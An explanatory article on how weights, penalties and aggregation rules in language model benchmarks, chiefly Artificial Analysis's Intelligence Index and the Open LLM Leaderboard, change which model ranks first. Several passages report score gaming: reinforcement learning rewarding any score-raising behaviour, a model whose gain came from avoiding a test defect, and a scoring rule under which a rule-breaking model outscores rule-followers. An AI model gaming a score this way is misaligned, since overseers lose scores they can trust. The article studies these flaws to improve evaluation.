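# How scoring weights and penalties in language model benchmarks shape what they measure

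## What a benchmark score is made of

A benchmark for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a fixed set of tasks and a rule that turns a model's answers into a number. A leaderboard ranks models by that number. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition, a dataset and a metric, but also requires that a community of researchers has adopted the pair as its common way of comparing methods. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers consult them before choosing one. Benchmarks have also entered policy, and *BetterBench* gives Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act as an example.

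Critics of benchmarks have mostly focused on the tasks, some of which have become too easy while others have leaked into training data. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) observe in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* that the rule for adding up the points has received far less scrutiny. Changing that rule alone can change which of two models ranks first. The rule sets how much each part of a test counts and how much worse a wrong answer scores than no answer, and developers who want a higher score have reason to care about both.

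### From one answer to a place on a leaderboard

The smallest unit of a benchmark is the item, a single question or task. A grader is any procedure that turns a model's attempt at an item into a result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides graders into code, language models and people. Code that runs tests or compares strings is cheap and gives the same result every time, but it rejects good answers that come in an unexpected form. Language models can grade free text but are less consistent. Developers use human experts as the standard for checking the other two, but experts are slow and expensive.

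Models also vary from run to run, so testers often repeat an item, and how they combine the results is a scoring decision. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time and attempts each item three times, its expected score is 75% when the attempts are averaged, 98% when one success is enough for credit, and 42% when all three must succeed. Anthropic recommends requiring one success for tools where a single working solution is enough, and requiring success on every attempt for agents that customers rely on every time.

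Items make up a component, which is a test, category or quality dimension that enters a larger total. A component's stated weight is the share of the combined score that the designers assign to it. For example, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, publishes the rules for its Intelligence Index. Version 5, which the firm launched in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), combines nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Each category has a weight of 25%.

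One of the nine, AA-Omniscience, consists of 3,000 factual questions. According to Artificial Analysis's published methodology, a language model labels each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Suppose a model gets 1,500 questions right, gets 600 wrong and abstains on the other 900. Its accuracy is 50%. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, which is 600 out of 1,500, or 40%. Accuracy has a weight of 10% in the index, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. The model therefore gets 0.10 × 50 + 0.05 × 60 = 8 index points from this test, out of a possible 15.

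Similar arithmetic on the other eight tests produces the number on the leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a score of 65 for that model, the leader. The mid-November ranking in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

For most of the index, one item is worth its component's stated weight divided by the number of items in that component.

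| Component | Kind of item | Items | Stated weight | Index points per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2, hard subset | physics problems | 40 | 10% | 0.25 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific research tasks | 70 | 15% | 0.21 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | software and system tasks | 66 | 10% | 0.15 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to open-source code | 132 | 15% | 0.11 |
| GDP.pdf | tasks on long documents | 100 | 5% | 0.05 |
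| HLE-Diamond | expert exam questions | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 |
| AutomationBench-AA | workflows in office software | 657 | 5% | 0.008 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy only | factual questions | 3,000 | 10% | 0.003 |

One physics problem counts as much as 25 exam questions, or as 75 factual questions if only accuracy is counted. The one-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 equals the value of four physics problems. These ratios depend on both the weights and the number of items, so adding ten physics problems at the same stated weight would cut the value of each from 0.25 to 0.20 points.

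The table leaves out the hallucination rate, where the value of an answer depends on the model's other answers, and AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. Much of the grading in AA-Briefcase compares two models' work side by side, and the result is an Elo rating, as used in chess. To put the rating on the common scale, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5, which at a weight of 15% adds 7.5 points to the index.

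### The general form, and why only ratios matter

Many scores, whatever their subject, have this form:

S = Σ wᵢrᵢ − Σ dᵢeᵢ

Here i runs over the items. The result rᵢ is 1 for a right answer, 0 for anything else, or a fraction where the grader gives partial credit, and wᵢ is the number of points a full result is worth. The error eᵢ is 1 if the model made a mistake that the designers penalize and 0 otherwise, and dᵢ is the number of points they deduct for it. In most of the tests in the table, every dᵢ is zero, so a wrong answer and an abstention score the same. Some rules do not fit the formula. In AutomationBench-AA, a task scores zero if the model breaks any of the task's prohibitions, however much else it got done. No sum of separate terms can reproduce this kind of condition, called a gate.

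Multiplying all the w's and d's by the same positive number a, or adding a constant b to every model's score, does not change the ranking. The first change multiplies every score S by a, so with both changes the model with the larger S also has the larger aS + b. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, makes the corresponding point about decisions: scaling all costs changes only the unit of account, shifting them changes only the baseline, and the best decision stays the same.

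The effect of a one-point penalty for a wrong answer depends on the reward for a right answer. The penalty d should therefore be measured relative to the reward w, as the ratio L = d/w. On a scale where a right answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0, a wrong answer scores −L.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 items, model A answers every item and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Model B answers only when its confidence is fairly high. It gets 60 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 35.

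| Points for a right answer | Points off for a wrong answer | L | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 55 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 670 | 595 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 400 | 550 |

A deduction of one point puts B first when a right answer earns 1 and leaves A first when it earns 10. The scores are level at L = 0.4, where 70 − 30L equals 60 − 5L, and B leads for any larger penalty. Neither model has learned or forgotten anything between the rows. (L also fixes the confidence threshold, the probability of being right above which answering beats abstaining on average.)

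A designer can freely rescale the whole score, but rescaling a single component changes its weight, even if the published percentages stay the same. If Artificial Analysis divided its Elo ratings by 1,000 instead of 2,000, a lead of 100 rating points in AA-Briefcase would add 1.5 index points instead of 0.75, provided the scores stayed within the limits of the scale. The stated weight would still be 15%. This is one reason a component's effective weight, its actual contribution to the differences between models, can differ from its stated weight.

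The freedom to shift also requires every outcome to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found that a table of costs supplied with a dataset of German loan applicants broke this rule. In the table, lending to a customer who defaults costs 5, refusing a customer who would have repaid costs 1 (the profit the bank missed), and the other two outcomes cost nothing. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. If the bank has one applicant for each of the four outcomes, it earns 1 and loses 5, for a net loss of 4. If it instead has four customers who borrow and repay, it gains 4. The bank is 8 better off in the second case, but the table's total costs for the two cases differ by only 6.

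A benchmark designer can make the same mistake by awarding 1 point for a right answer and deducting 1 for an abstention as a missed opportunity. This counts the missed point twice, and if a wrong answer also loses 1 point, guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers are consistent, as are 0, −1 and −2, which rank any set of models in the same order as the first scheme.

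The effect of a penalty depends on how often the error can occur as well as on the penalty's size. For programs that sort cases into two classes, Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) reduce the problem to the ratio between the penalties for the two kinds of error, each multiplied by how common its class is. Similarly, in a benchmark of a thousand items, a 10-point penalty for an error that is possible on only two items can remove at most 20 points, while a 0.1-point penalty that can apply to every item can remove up to 100.

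### Equal weights are also weights

Most benchmarks average their items uniformly instead of choosing weights. Haupt and colleagues point out that this treats every item as equally valuable, which is a substantive judgement and an odd one to make by default. It also makes each topic's weight depend on how many items the benchmark's creators collected for it. Terminal-Bench-Science contains 19 tasks from the life sciences and 8 from the earth sciences, so the life sciences count more than twice as much in a plain average over tasks.

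Benchmark designers often choose weights carefully at one level of scoring and use equal weights at the next. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research practical questions and write reports, grades each report against a rubric, a list of criteria to which annotators assign points based on importance. A report that meets criteria worth 5 and 2 points and misses one worth 3 scores 7/10 on its task. The final score is the simple mean over tasks, so a task with thirty criteria counts the same as one with three. This keeps tasks with long rubrics from dominating the score, but it treats all tasks as equally important.

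There is some evidence that weighting all criteria equally reduces accuracy. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) compared ways of weighting rubric criteria on six benchmarks, and equal weights did worse than nearly all the alternatives. But asking a language model directly for weights helped only a little, and on some of the benchmarks it did worse than equal weights. A designer without good information about which criteria matter most may do no better by guessing than by weighting them equally.

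### Describing, choosing, aiming

People use a benchmark's final score to describe models, choose between them, and set development targets. A scoring rule can be adequate for one purpose and poor for another.

A description of a model's ability has to apply to tasks outside the test. An ability generalises if it holds up on tasks the model has not seen before. A model that has memorised the answers to a test scores highly, but its ability does not extend beyond those questions. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test without differing significantly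 on the wider population, which is a reason not to read much into a one-point lead. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions that resemble those in the test.

Someone choosing a model needs a ranking that fits the intended work. An accountant, for example, gains little from a model's skill at physics problems. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes indexes for single professions, with weights that reflect how often each capability comes up in the field's tasks. Its finance and accounting index gives 30% of the weight to carrying out office projects and 25% to business knowledge. Price can also outweigh small differences in score. In Artificial Analysis's November figures, GPT-6.2 Sol matches the older GPT-6 Astra on the general index at roughly 15% of the cost per task.

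When developers use a score as a target, it also changes the models it measures. Anthropic recommends tests with low initial pass rates because they give a team "a hill to climb", but warns that a one-sided test produces a one-sided product. If the items only check whether an agent searches the web when it should, the agent may end up searching for almost everything. When Anthropic's engineers built tests for web search in Claude, they included questions the model should answer from memory, and needed many rounds of revision to get the balance right.

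Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, is the most direct way to train a model toward a score. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This reinforces any behavior that raises the score, whether or not the person who wrote the grader intended it.

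Haupt and colleagues model mathematically how a laboratory weighs the benefit of a higher score against the expense of the effort to achieve it. In their model, the best amount of effort is proportional to the weights, so doubling every weight doubles the effort without changing how it is divided among activities. Doubling a single weight shifts effort towards the items it covers and any others that improve with them. Effort also shifts towards improvements that are less expensive to make. In the small open models they studied, training on example answers was the least expensive way to improve half of the items, reinforcement learning was the least expensive for about a third, and more general pretraining for only 14%. On these figures, uniform averaging would steer a laboratory towards items that example answers can improve, though the models were far smaller than the leading ones and the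 proportions may not hold for those.

A rising score can therefore reflect greater ability or a better fit to the scoring rule. A better fit that raises the score without a matching gain in the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure is a scoring exploit, which can occur without any intent to cheat. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case in which a newer model appeared to be clearly better at database queries. The model tended to limit the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Much of the improvement disappeared after an engineer fixed the defect.

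Scores can also understate what a model can do. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…" and some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. Anthropic reports that the same model scored 95% with these faults corrected and a less restrictive set-up for running the agent. It is unclear how much of the 53-point gain came from the corrections and how much from the new set-up.

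## Stated weights and effective weights

A stated weight sets the exchange rate between components. If coding and science each have a weight of 25%, a model can make up for a lost point in coding by gaining a point in science. But a category's effect on the ranking also depends on how much the models' scores in it differ. If every model scores between 88 and 90 in coding, that category barely separates them.

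A component's effective weight takes these differences into account. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace the measure to work on psychological testing by Stanley and Wang in 1968. If the combined score y is the sum of the components xᵢ, each multiplied by its stated weight wᵢ, the effective weight of component i is

εᵢ = wᵢ × Cov(xᵢ, y) / Var(y)

The variance, Var(y), is the average squared distance of the models' combined scores from their mean. The covariance, Cov(xᵢ, y), is positive when models that do well on the component also tend to do well overall. The effective weights of all components add up to 1.

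Suppose two uncorrelated tests each have a stated weight of 50%. The models' scores have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 2 points on the first test and 20 points on the second. The first test contributes 0.5² × 2² = 1 to the variance of the combined score, and the second contributes 0.5² × 20² = 100. Their effective weights are 1/101 and 100/101, or about 1% and 99%.

A designer could equalise the two contributions by giving the first test a weight of 91% and the second 9%. A one-point gain on the first test would raise the overall score about ten times as much as a one-point gain on the second, which may not be what the designer wants to reward. When the spreads differ, no set of weights can give the two tests both equal credit per point and equal influence on the ranking.

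Correlations also shift effective weights. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, giving each equal weight. The three sets of scores have equal spreads, but teaching and administration scores correlate at 0.7 with each other and not at all with publications. The effective weights are then 23% for publications and 39% for each of the other two, because people who score well on teaching tend to score well on administration too. A leaderboard with two similar coding tests and one test of factual knowledge would favor coding in the same way.

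An effective weight can even be negative. If the tests with spreads of 2 and 20 points had a correlation of −0.5, their effective weights would be about −4% and 104%, and models that did better on the first test would tend to rank lower overall. Paruolo and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the share of the total's variance that would disappear, on average, if one could hold the component fixed. When the component and the total are linearly related, this share equals their squared correlation. It is never negative, but the shares of correlated components can add up to more than 1. In the dean's case, the shares are 0.23, 0.66 and 0.66.

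### Hidden weights

*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) uses a made-up benchmark of 12 prompts, 7 of them about mathematics, to illustrate how the number of questions on a topic acts as a hidden weight. The model that is best at mathematics ranks first, but it loses the lead when the prompts are weighted to correct for their overlap.

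The science category of the Intelligence Index has a similar tilt towards the physical sciences. According to Artificial Analysis, all 40 CritPt problems are in physics, and 17 of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science come from the physical sciences. Together these make up 57 of the category's 110 problems (52%) and, at the stated weights, 13.6 of its 25 index points. The life sciences account for 4.1 points, mathematics for 3.6, engineering for 1.9 and the earth sciences for 1.7.

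Weighting tests equally stops large tests from dominating, but small tests then contribute a larger share of the noise. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of openly available models. Pooling all questions made the results mostly reflect the largest test, MMLU. The leaderboard's equally weighted average of six tests behaved more like the smallest, GSM8K, because the sampling variance of a test's score is inversely proportional to its number of questions.

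CritPt and HLE-Diamond each have a 10% weight in the Intelligence Index. For a model that scores 50%, chance in the selection of questions produces a standard error of up to 7.9 points on CritPt's 40 problems and 1.6 points on HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions. After weighting, these errors are up to 0.8 index points for CritPt and 0.16 for HLE-Diamond, so part of CritPt's effective weight can be noise.

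A saturated test, where all the leading models score near the maximum, keeps its stated weight but loses most of its effective weight among those models, because it adds about the same number of points to each total. Artificial Analysis dealt with this in CritPt by dropping the 30 of its 70 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. If two models both solve those 30 and differ by eight problems on the other 40, the gap between them is 11 points on the full test and 20 points on the 40 alone. At the same 10% weight, the gap in the index grows from 1.1 points to 2.

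When a benchmark includes two tests of nearly the same ability, that ability gets double weight. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined scores from six tests for 4,576 models. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro left nine of the top ten models in the top ten, but the leader dropped to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

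Categories within a test can overlap too. Sha and Zhao found that the 20 categories of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software tools, fall into seven groups. One group contains six categories and another contains one, so weighting every category equally would give the first group six times the weight of the second.

Converting AA-Briefcase's Elo ratings to a common scale introduces another hidden weight. A 100-point Elo lead adds 0.75 points to the index, as much as a 15-percentage-point lead on a component weighted at 5%, such as GDP.pdf. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of head-to-head comparisons.

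In September, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra was about 85 Elo points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase and 5 percentage points ahead on GDP.pdf. With the current weights and conversion, these leads add 0.64 and 0.25 index points, respectively. Artificial Analysis may adjust the conversion as models improve, which would change how many index points such a lead adds.

Designers could instead standardise each component by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all components have the same spread. But as Paruolo and colleagues point out, the mean and standard deviation change over time, which makes successive editions of an index harder to compare. On a leaderboard, each new model would change the scores of all the others.

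Benchmarks also need a rule for missing results. Suppose a model scores 60 on three of four equally weighted tests and has no result on the fourth, where other models average 30. Its combined score is 45 if the missing result counts as zero, 52.5 if it counts as the other models' average, and 60 if the designers average only the remaining three tests. Raschka's (2026) gallery of model architectures shows category scores based on the Intelligence Index and leaves a category blank when any of its inputs is missing. This avoids inventing a result, but a model with a blank score can't be ranked.

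Artificial Analysis counts some missing capabilities as wrong answers. Of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, 272 come with an image. A model that cannot process images receives only the text of those questions, and Artificial Analysis still grades it on all 1,000. A model that would get half of the questions right with the images, but none of the 272 right without them, would score 36% instead of 50% and lose 1.4 index points. This is reasonable for a buyer who needs a model that can read charts, but not for one who works only with text.

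### How the Intelligence Index changed

In each of the current index's four categories, one test has 60% of the weight: AA-Briefcase in knowledge work, FrontierCode in coding, Terminal-Bench-Science in science and AA-Omniscience in the general category. The table shows how the test weights changed in 2026. Where Artificial Analysis replaced a test with a newer version, both versions appear in the same row.

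| Test | Kind of task | v4.1 (June) | v4.2 (September) | v5.0 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | office work from 44 occupations | 20% | 10% | – |
| AA-Briefcase | long office projects | – | 15% | 15% |
| τ³-Banking | customer service | 14% | 5% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | workflows in office software | – | – | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | long professional documents | – | 10% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench | software and system tasks | 16% | 10% | 10% |
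| SciCode | scientific programming | 8% | 10% | – |
| FrontierCode | changes to open-source code | – | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific research tasks | – | – | 15% |
| CritPt | physics problems | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, HLE-Diamond | expert exam questions | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | science questions | 6% | – | – |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long texts | 6% | 5% | – |
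| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | factual questions | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | factual questions | 4% | 5% | 5% |

Version 4.0, released in January, also had four equally weighted categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general. Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, which AI companies had long cited in their marketing, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder reported that the highest score fell to 50, from 73 in the previous version. The drop reflected harder tests and new weights, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

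In version 4.1, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of the agents category from 25% to 34% and lowered the weight of the general category to 18%. The firm described this as a shift towards agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the test no longer separated the leading models.

Version 4.2 removed GPQA Diamond for the same reason. It also doubled the weight on tests with private questions or answers to 40%, to make the index harder for developers to game. Artificial Analysis had delayed the update to keep the index stable during several major model launches. Version 4.3, later in September, moved τ³-Banking's 5% weight to AutomationBench-AA and left the other weights unchanged.

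Version 5.0 returned to four equal categories, with knowledge work replacing agents. It dropped GDPval-AA, the largest component in June, and gave two new tests a combined 30% of the weight. The weight on agentic tests rose from 50% in version 4.1 to 60%, because many of the coding and science tests are now agentic too. The category weights alone would suggest a decrease, since the agents category is gone.

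### Testing whether a ranking depends on the weights

If one model scores higher than another on every component, it also has the higher combined score under any positive weights. Otherwise, some set of weights reverses their order, and in practice it matters how far those weights are from the published ones.

Suppose model A leads model B by d on one component and by r on the weighted average of the others, whose relative weights stay fixed. If the component has weight w, A's overall lead is wd + (1 − w)r. When d and r have opposite signs, this lead reaches zero at the component's flip weight, w = r / (r − d). When they have the same sign, changing this one weight can never reverse the order.

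In the following hypothetical example, A has an average of 50 and B has an average of 49.

| Category, each 25% | Model A | Model B | d | r | B leads when the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 60 | 50 | 10 | −2 | falls below 17% |
| Coding | 50 | 48 | 2 | 0.7 | never |
| Science | 40 | 50 | −10 | 4.7 | rises above 32% |
| General | 50 | 48 | 2 | 0.7 | never |

Raising the weight of science from 25% to 32% is a smaller change than the nine points Artificial Analysis added to the agents category in June. An even smaller change, moving five percentage points from knowledge work to science, would be enough to make A and B tie.

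Real models can have profiles as uneven as these. In Raschka's data from early November, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category, and its total was 26.0. Moving ten percentage points of weight from science to knowledge work would raise that total by 2.8 points. For comparison, the top three models in the index were within three points of each other in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

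Researchers can also draw many sets of weights at random and count how often the models' ranking changes. Ailem and colleagues tried 100,000 random weightings of the questions in each of four benchmarks, with 8 to 14 models per benchmark. On three of the benchmarks, a model's score could change by up to 10%. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings. On CNN/Daily Mail, which tests news summarisation, scores changed by at most 3%, and fewer than 0.01% of the weightings reversed a pair of models.

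Ailem and colleagues applied these weightings to single questions, not whole tests, and drew them uniformly at random. This is equivalent to the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard method for estimating how much a result depends on the particular sample. The swaps on ANLI therefore mostly show that its 1,200 questions were too few to separate two nearly tied models. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a designer deliberately favoring one kind of task.

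Sha and Zhao tried 10,000 random weightings of the six tests in the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leader changed in 38% of the weightings, and 23 different models came first at least once. A test's weight averaged 17% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so many of the weightings were far from equal. When Sha and Zhao drew weights closer to equal, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, the leader still changed in 12% of cases. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

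The leaderboard had thousands of models, so many were close competitors for first place. Benchmarks with fewer models often have more stable rankings. A common measure of stability is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests 13 models on financial tasks, averages nine metrics. Dropping any one metric gave a τ of at least 0.974, so at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed order.

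*BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking tasks, grades work against criteria worth 1, 3, 5 or 10 points. The ranking stayed fairly stable when all criteria counted equally (τ = 0.944) and when one category at a time had its weight tripled.

When weights change, a high overall correlation between the old and new rankings can hide large changes among entries with close scores. *ABAQUS* (2026) is an index of the digital resources available for 4,559 languages, not a model benchmark, but it has the same structure. Its ranking under equal weights had a correlation of 0.96 with the original ranking overall, but only 0.22 within one band of scores. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how far language models change their style when prompted, found a similar pattern. The same four models ranked highest under every combined scoring rule, but the order of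 the top three depended on the weights. It would be more accurate for such a benchmark to report a top group than a single winner.

### When equal weights are good enough

The best-known argument for equal weights comes from research on prediction. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) proved that under very general conditions, equal weights can replace the best-fitting weights in a regression with almost no loss of accuracy, and showed that they are more robust. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) similarly defended equal weights for predicting outcomes such as students' grades.

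Weights matter less when the components are correlated, because moving weight from one component to another then replaces a signal with a similar one. Suppose K components have the same spread, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. If the stated weights add up to 1, the correlation between the weighted total and the equal average is

√[ ((1 − ρ)/K + ρ) / ((1 − ρ)Σwᵢ² + ρ) ]

For four components, this gives the following results.

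| Weights | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

With a correlation of 0.7, even a weight of 70% on one component produces nearly the same scores as equal weights.

Paruolo and colleagues found the same effect in the 2009 Human Development Index, which ranks countries, and considered it a problem. The stated weights of its four indicators ranged from 11% to 33%, but the indicators were so strongly correlated that all four had a similar influence on the total. The weights were "little more than cosmetic", and readers would have been misled if they used them to judge what the index measured.

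Even where correlations were weaker, influence did not always match the weights. In the Times Higher Education Supplement's 2008 university ranking, the teacher-student ratio had a stated weight of 20% but only 9% of the total influence. In the Sustainable Society Index, fixing one component would have removed roughly two thirds of the variance, while fixing another with the same stated weight would have removed less than a tenth, because some of the components were negatively correlated.

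Changing the weights often cannot solve this. Paruolo and colleagues calculated, for five indexes, the weights that would give each component its declared influence. Four of the indexes needed at least one negative weight, which would have lowered the scores of countries or universities for doing well. The designers of such an index would have to change its components, how it combines them, or their claims about what matters.

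Wainer and Dawes had an outcome to predict, such as a grade average, and could check which weights predicted it well. A general leaderboard usually has no such outcome, so its weights express a judgement about what matters. Paruolo and colleagues instead ask whether an index's results reflect that judgement.

For language models, the argument for equal weights is strongest when the models vary widely in ability. Larger models tend to be better at most things, and across all 4,576 models in Sha and Zhao's data, every pair of tests had a positive correlation. The 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of 0.95, so a designer could double the weight of economics or biology with little effect on the order of the models. A designer who wants to sort a large set of models into strong, middling and weak can use equal weights, after removing near-duplicate tests and checking how widely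 scores vary on each test.

The argument is weaker for models of similar strength. Sha and Zhao also examined 188 better-known models and found negative correlations for 6 of the 15 pairs of tests. The lowest was −0.64, between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. They proved that when two components have a correlation of ρ, the highest correlation a positively weighted total can have with both is √((1 + ρ)/2). For MATH and MuSR this is 0.42, so a combined score would be a poor guide to either. The negative correlations are specific to that group of models, and today's leading models may show a different pattern. In the full leaderboard, though, the tests also overlapped less among the strongest models than among those just below them. A buyer choosing between a few leading models should therefore use weights that fit the intended work and check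 the flip weights.

Even a strong correlation describes only the models that developers have already built. If a leaderboard gives one test a large weight because the weights seem not to matter, developers can train specifically for that test. Its scores then rise while the others do not, the correlation weakens, and the weight starts to affect the ranking.

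## Averages, minimums and gates

A weighted average lets strength in one component offset weakness in another, whatever the weights. A buyer who needs both abilities may want a scoring rule that makes weakness harder to offset.

Suppose model A scores 90 on one component and 30 on another, while model B scores 58 on both. The arithmetic mean adds the two scores and divides by two. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root. The minimum is the lower of the two.

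| Rule | Model A (90 and 30) | Model B (58 and 58) | Second score that a model with 90 needs to match B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 58 | 26 |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 58 | 37 |
| Minimum | 30 | 58 | 58 |

A wins under the arithmetic mean and loses under the other two rules. The rules also differ in how much they reward A's developer for improving its weaker component. Adding ten points to either component raises the arithmetic mean to 65. Adding them to the weaker component raises the geometric mean to 60 and the minimum to 40, while adding them to the stronger one raises the geometric mean to 55 and leaves the minimum at 30.

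Economists call goods perfect substitutes if one can always replace the other at a fixed rate. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta point out in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that a plain sum suits only such goods. Their example of the opposite case is left and right shoes, where more right shoes are worth almost nothing without more left ones. The minimum fits shoes exactly, since the number of pairs equals the smaller of the two counts. Most language model abilities probably lie somewhere in between.

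The geometric mean has an advantage when components come in different units, because doubling every model's score on one component multiplies all the combined scores by the same factor and keeps their order. But the geometric mean depends on where zero lies. If a designer added 200 points to all four scores in the example, A would lead 258.3 to 258.0, whereas a weighted sum would keep its order. The geometric mean therefore suits quantities with a meaningful zero, such as the share of tasks solved, better than Elo ratings.

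Components must be on a common scale for their minimum to be meaningful, because 58 on a hard test may reflect more ability than 58 on an easy one. Measurement error also lowers the minimum on average. If B's true level is 58 on both components and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lower of the two results will average about 55, and the average will fall further with more components.

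Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasonBench*, use both kinds of mean to test whether video generators can predict how a scene will develop. A video of a falling apple can look right in every still frame and still show the apple moving in a straight line where it should follow a curve. The main score is therefore a weighted geometric mean:

Score = accuracy^0.8 × dynamic score^0.2

Accuracy covers all the questions about a video, while the dynamic score covers only those about the order of events and their causes. A generator with an accuracy of 40 and a dynamic score of 10 gets 30 overall, compared with 34 under an arithmetic mean with the same weights. If its dynamic score were zero, it would get 0 instead of 32. Wu and colleagues also rate the videos' quality, using an arithmetic mean that gives 40% of the weight to reasoning, 30% to consistency over time and 30% to visual appeal.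 In this rating, gaining four points for visual appeal offsets losing three for reasoning.

### Goals without a ceiling

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but some measures have no upper limit, such as the money earned in Vending-Bench's simulated vending machine business. Suppose a benchmark gives up to 100 points for following rules and one point for every $100 of profit. A model that follows every rule and earns $1,000 scores 110. A model that breaks every rule and earns $12,000 scores 120. With enough profit, a model that breaks every rule can outscore any rule-following model with modest earnings.

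A common remedy is to award fewer points for each additional dollar. If the first $1,000 earns 10 points and each doubling adds another 10, the rule-breaker with $12,000 scores 46. It would need about $1 million to match the rule-follower's 110. A logarithmic score still has no upper limit, so a designer who never wants profit to make up for broken rules has to cap the points for profit. Artificial Analysis's limits on converted Elo ratings have this effect.

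The geometric mean gives diminishing returns on each component, because its logarithm is the average of the components' logarithms. But it does not cap any component's contribution, so with equal weights, a hundredfold increase in profit makes up for a drop in rule-following from 100% to 1%.

A score with diminishing returns on every dimension also rewards balance. For example, a model might have ten units of effort to divide between two goals. If its score is the sum of the units, putting all ten into one goal scores the same as putting five into each. If its score is the sum of their square roots, putting all ten into one goal scores about 3.2, while putting five into each scores about 4.5.

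Other dimensions have a target, and both too much and too little are bad. Body temperature is the standard example from biology, where homeostasis means keeping such a quantity near its target.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can pursue these kinds of goals over many steps. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple text-based tasks, with ten trials per task and 100 steps per trial. At each step, the model chose how much to consume or harvest, then received the new state and a reward.

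- **Sustainability:** harvest from a resource that regrows, without taking so much that it regrows more slowly.
- **One target:** keep one quantity near its target despite random changes.
- **Two targets:** do the same for two independent quantities.
- **Two unbounded goals:** divide a limited amount per step between two goals, each with diminishing returns.

Both models largely succeeded with one target. In the sustainability task, one harvested too little and the other too much, though neither exhausted the resource. The more striking failures occurred when there were two goals. In one trial with two targets, GPT-4o mini consumed more and more of one quantity, up to 325 units in a step. After 100 steps, that quantity was almost 11,000 units above its target, while the other was 3 above.

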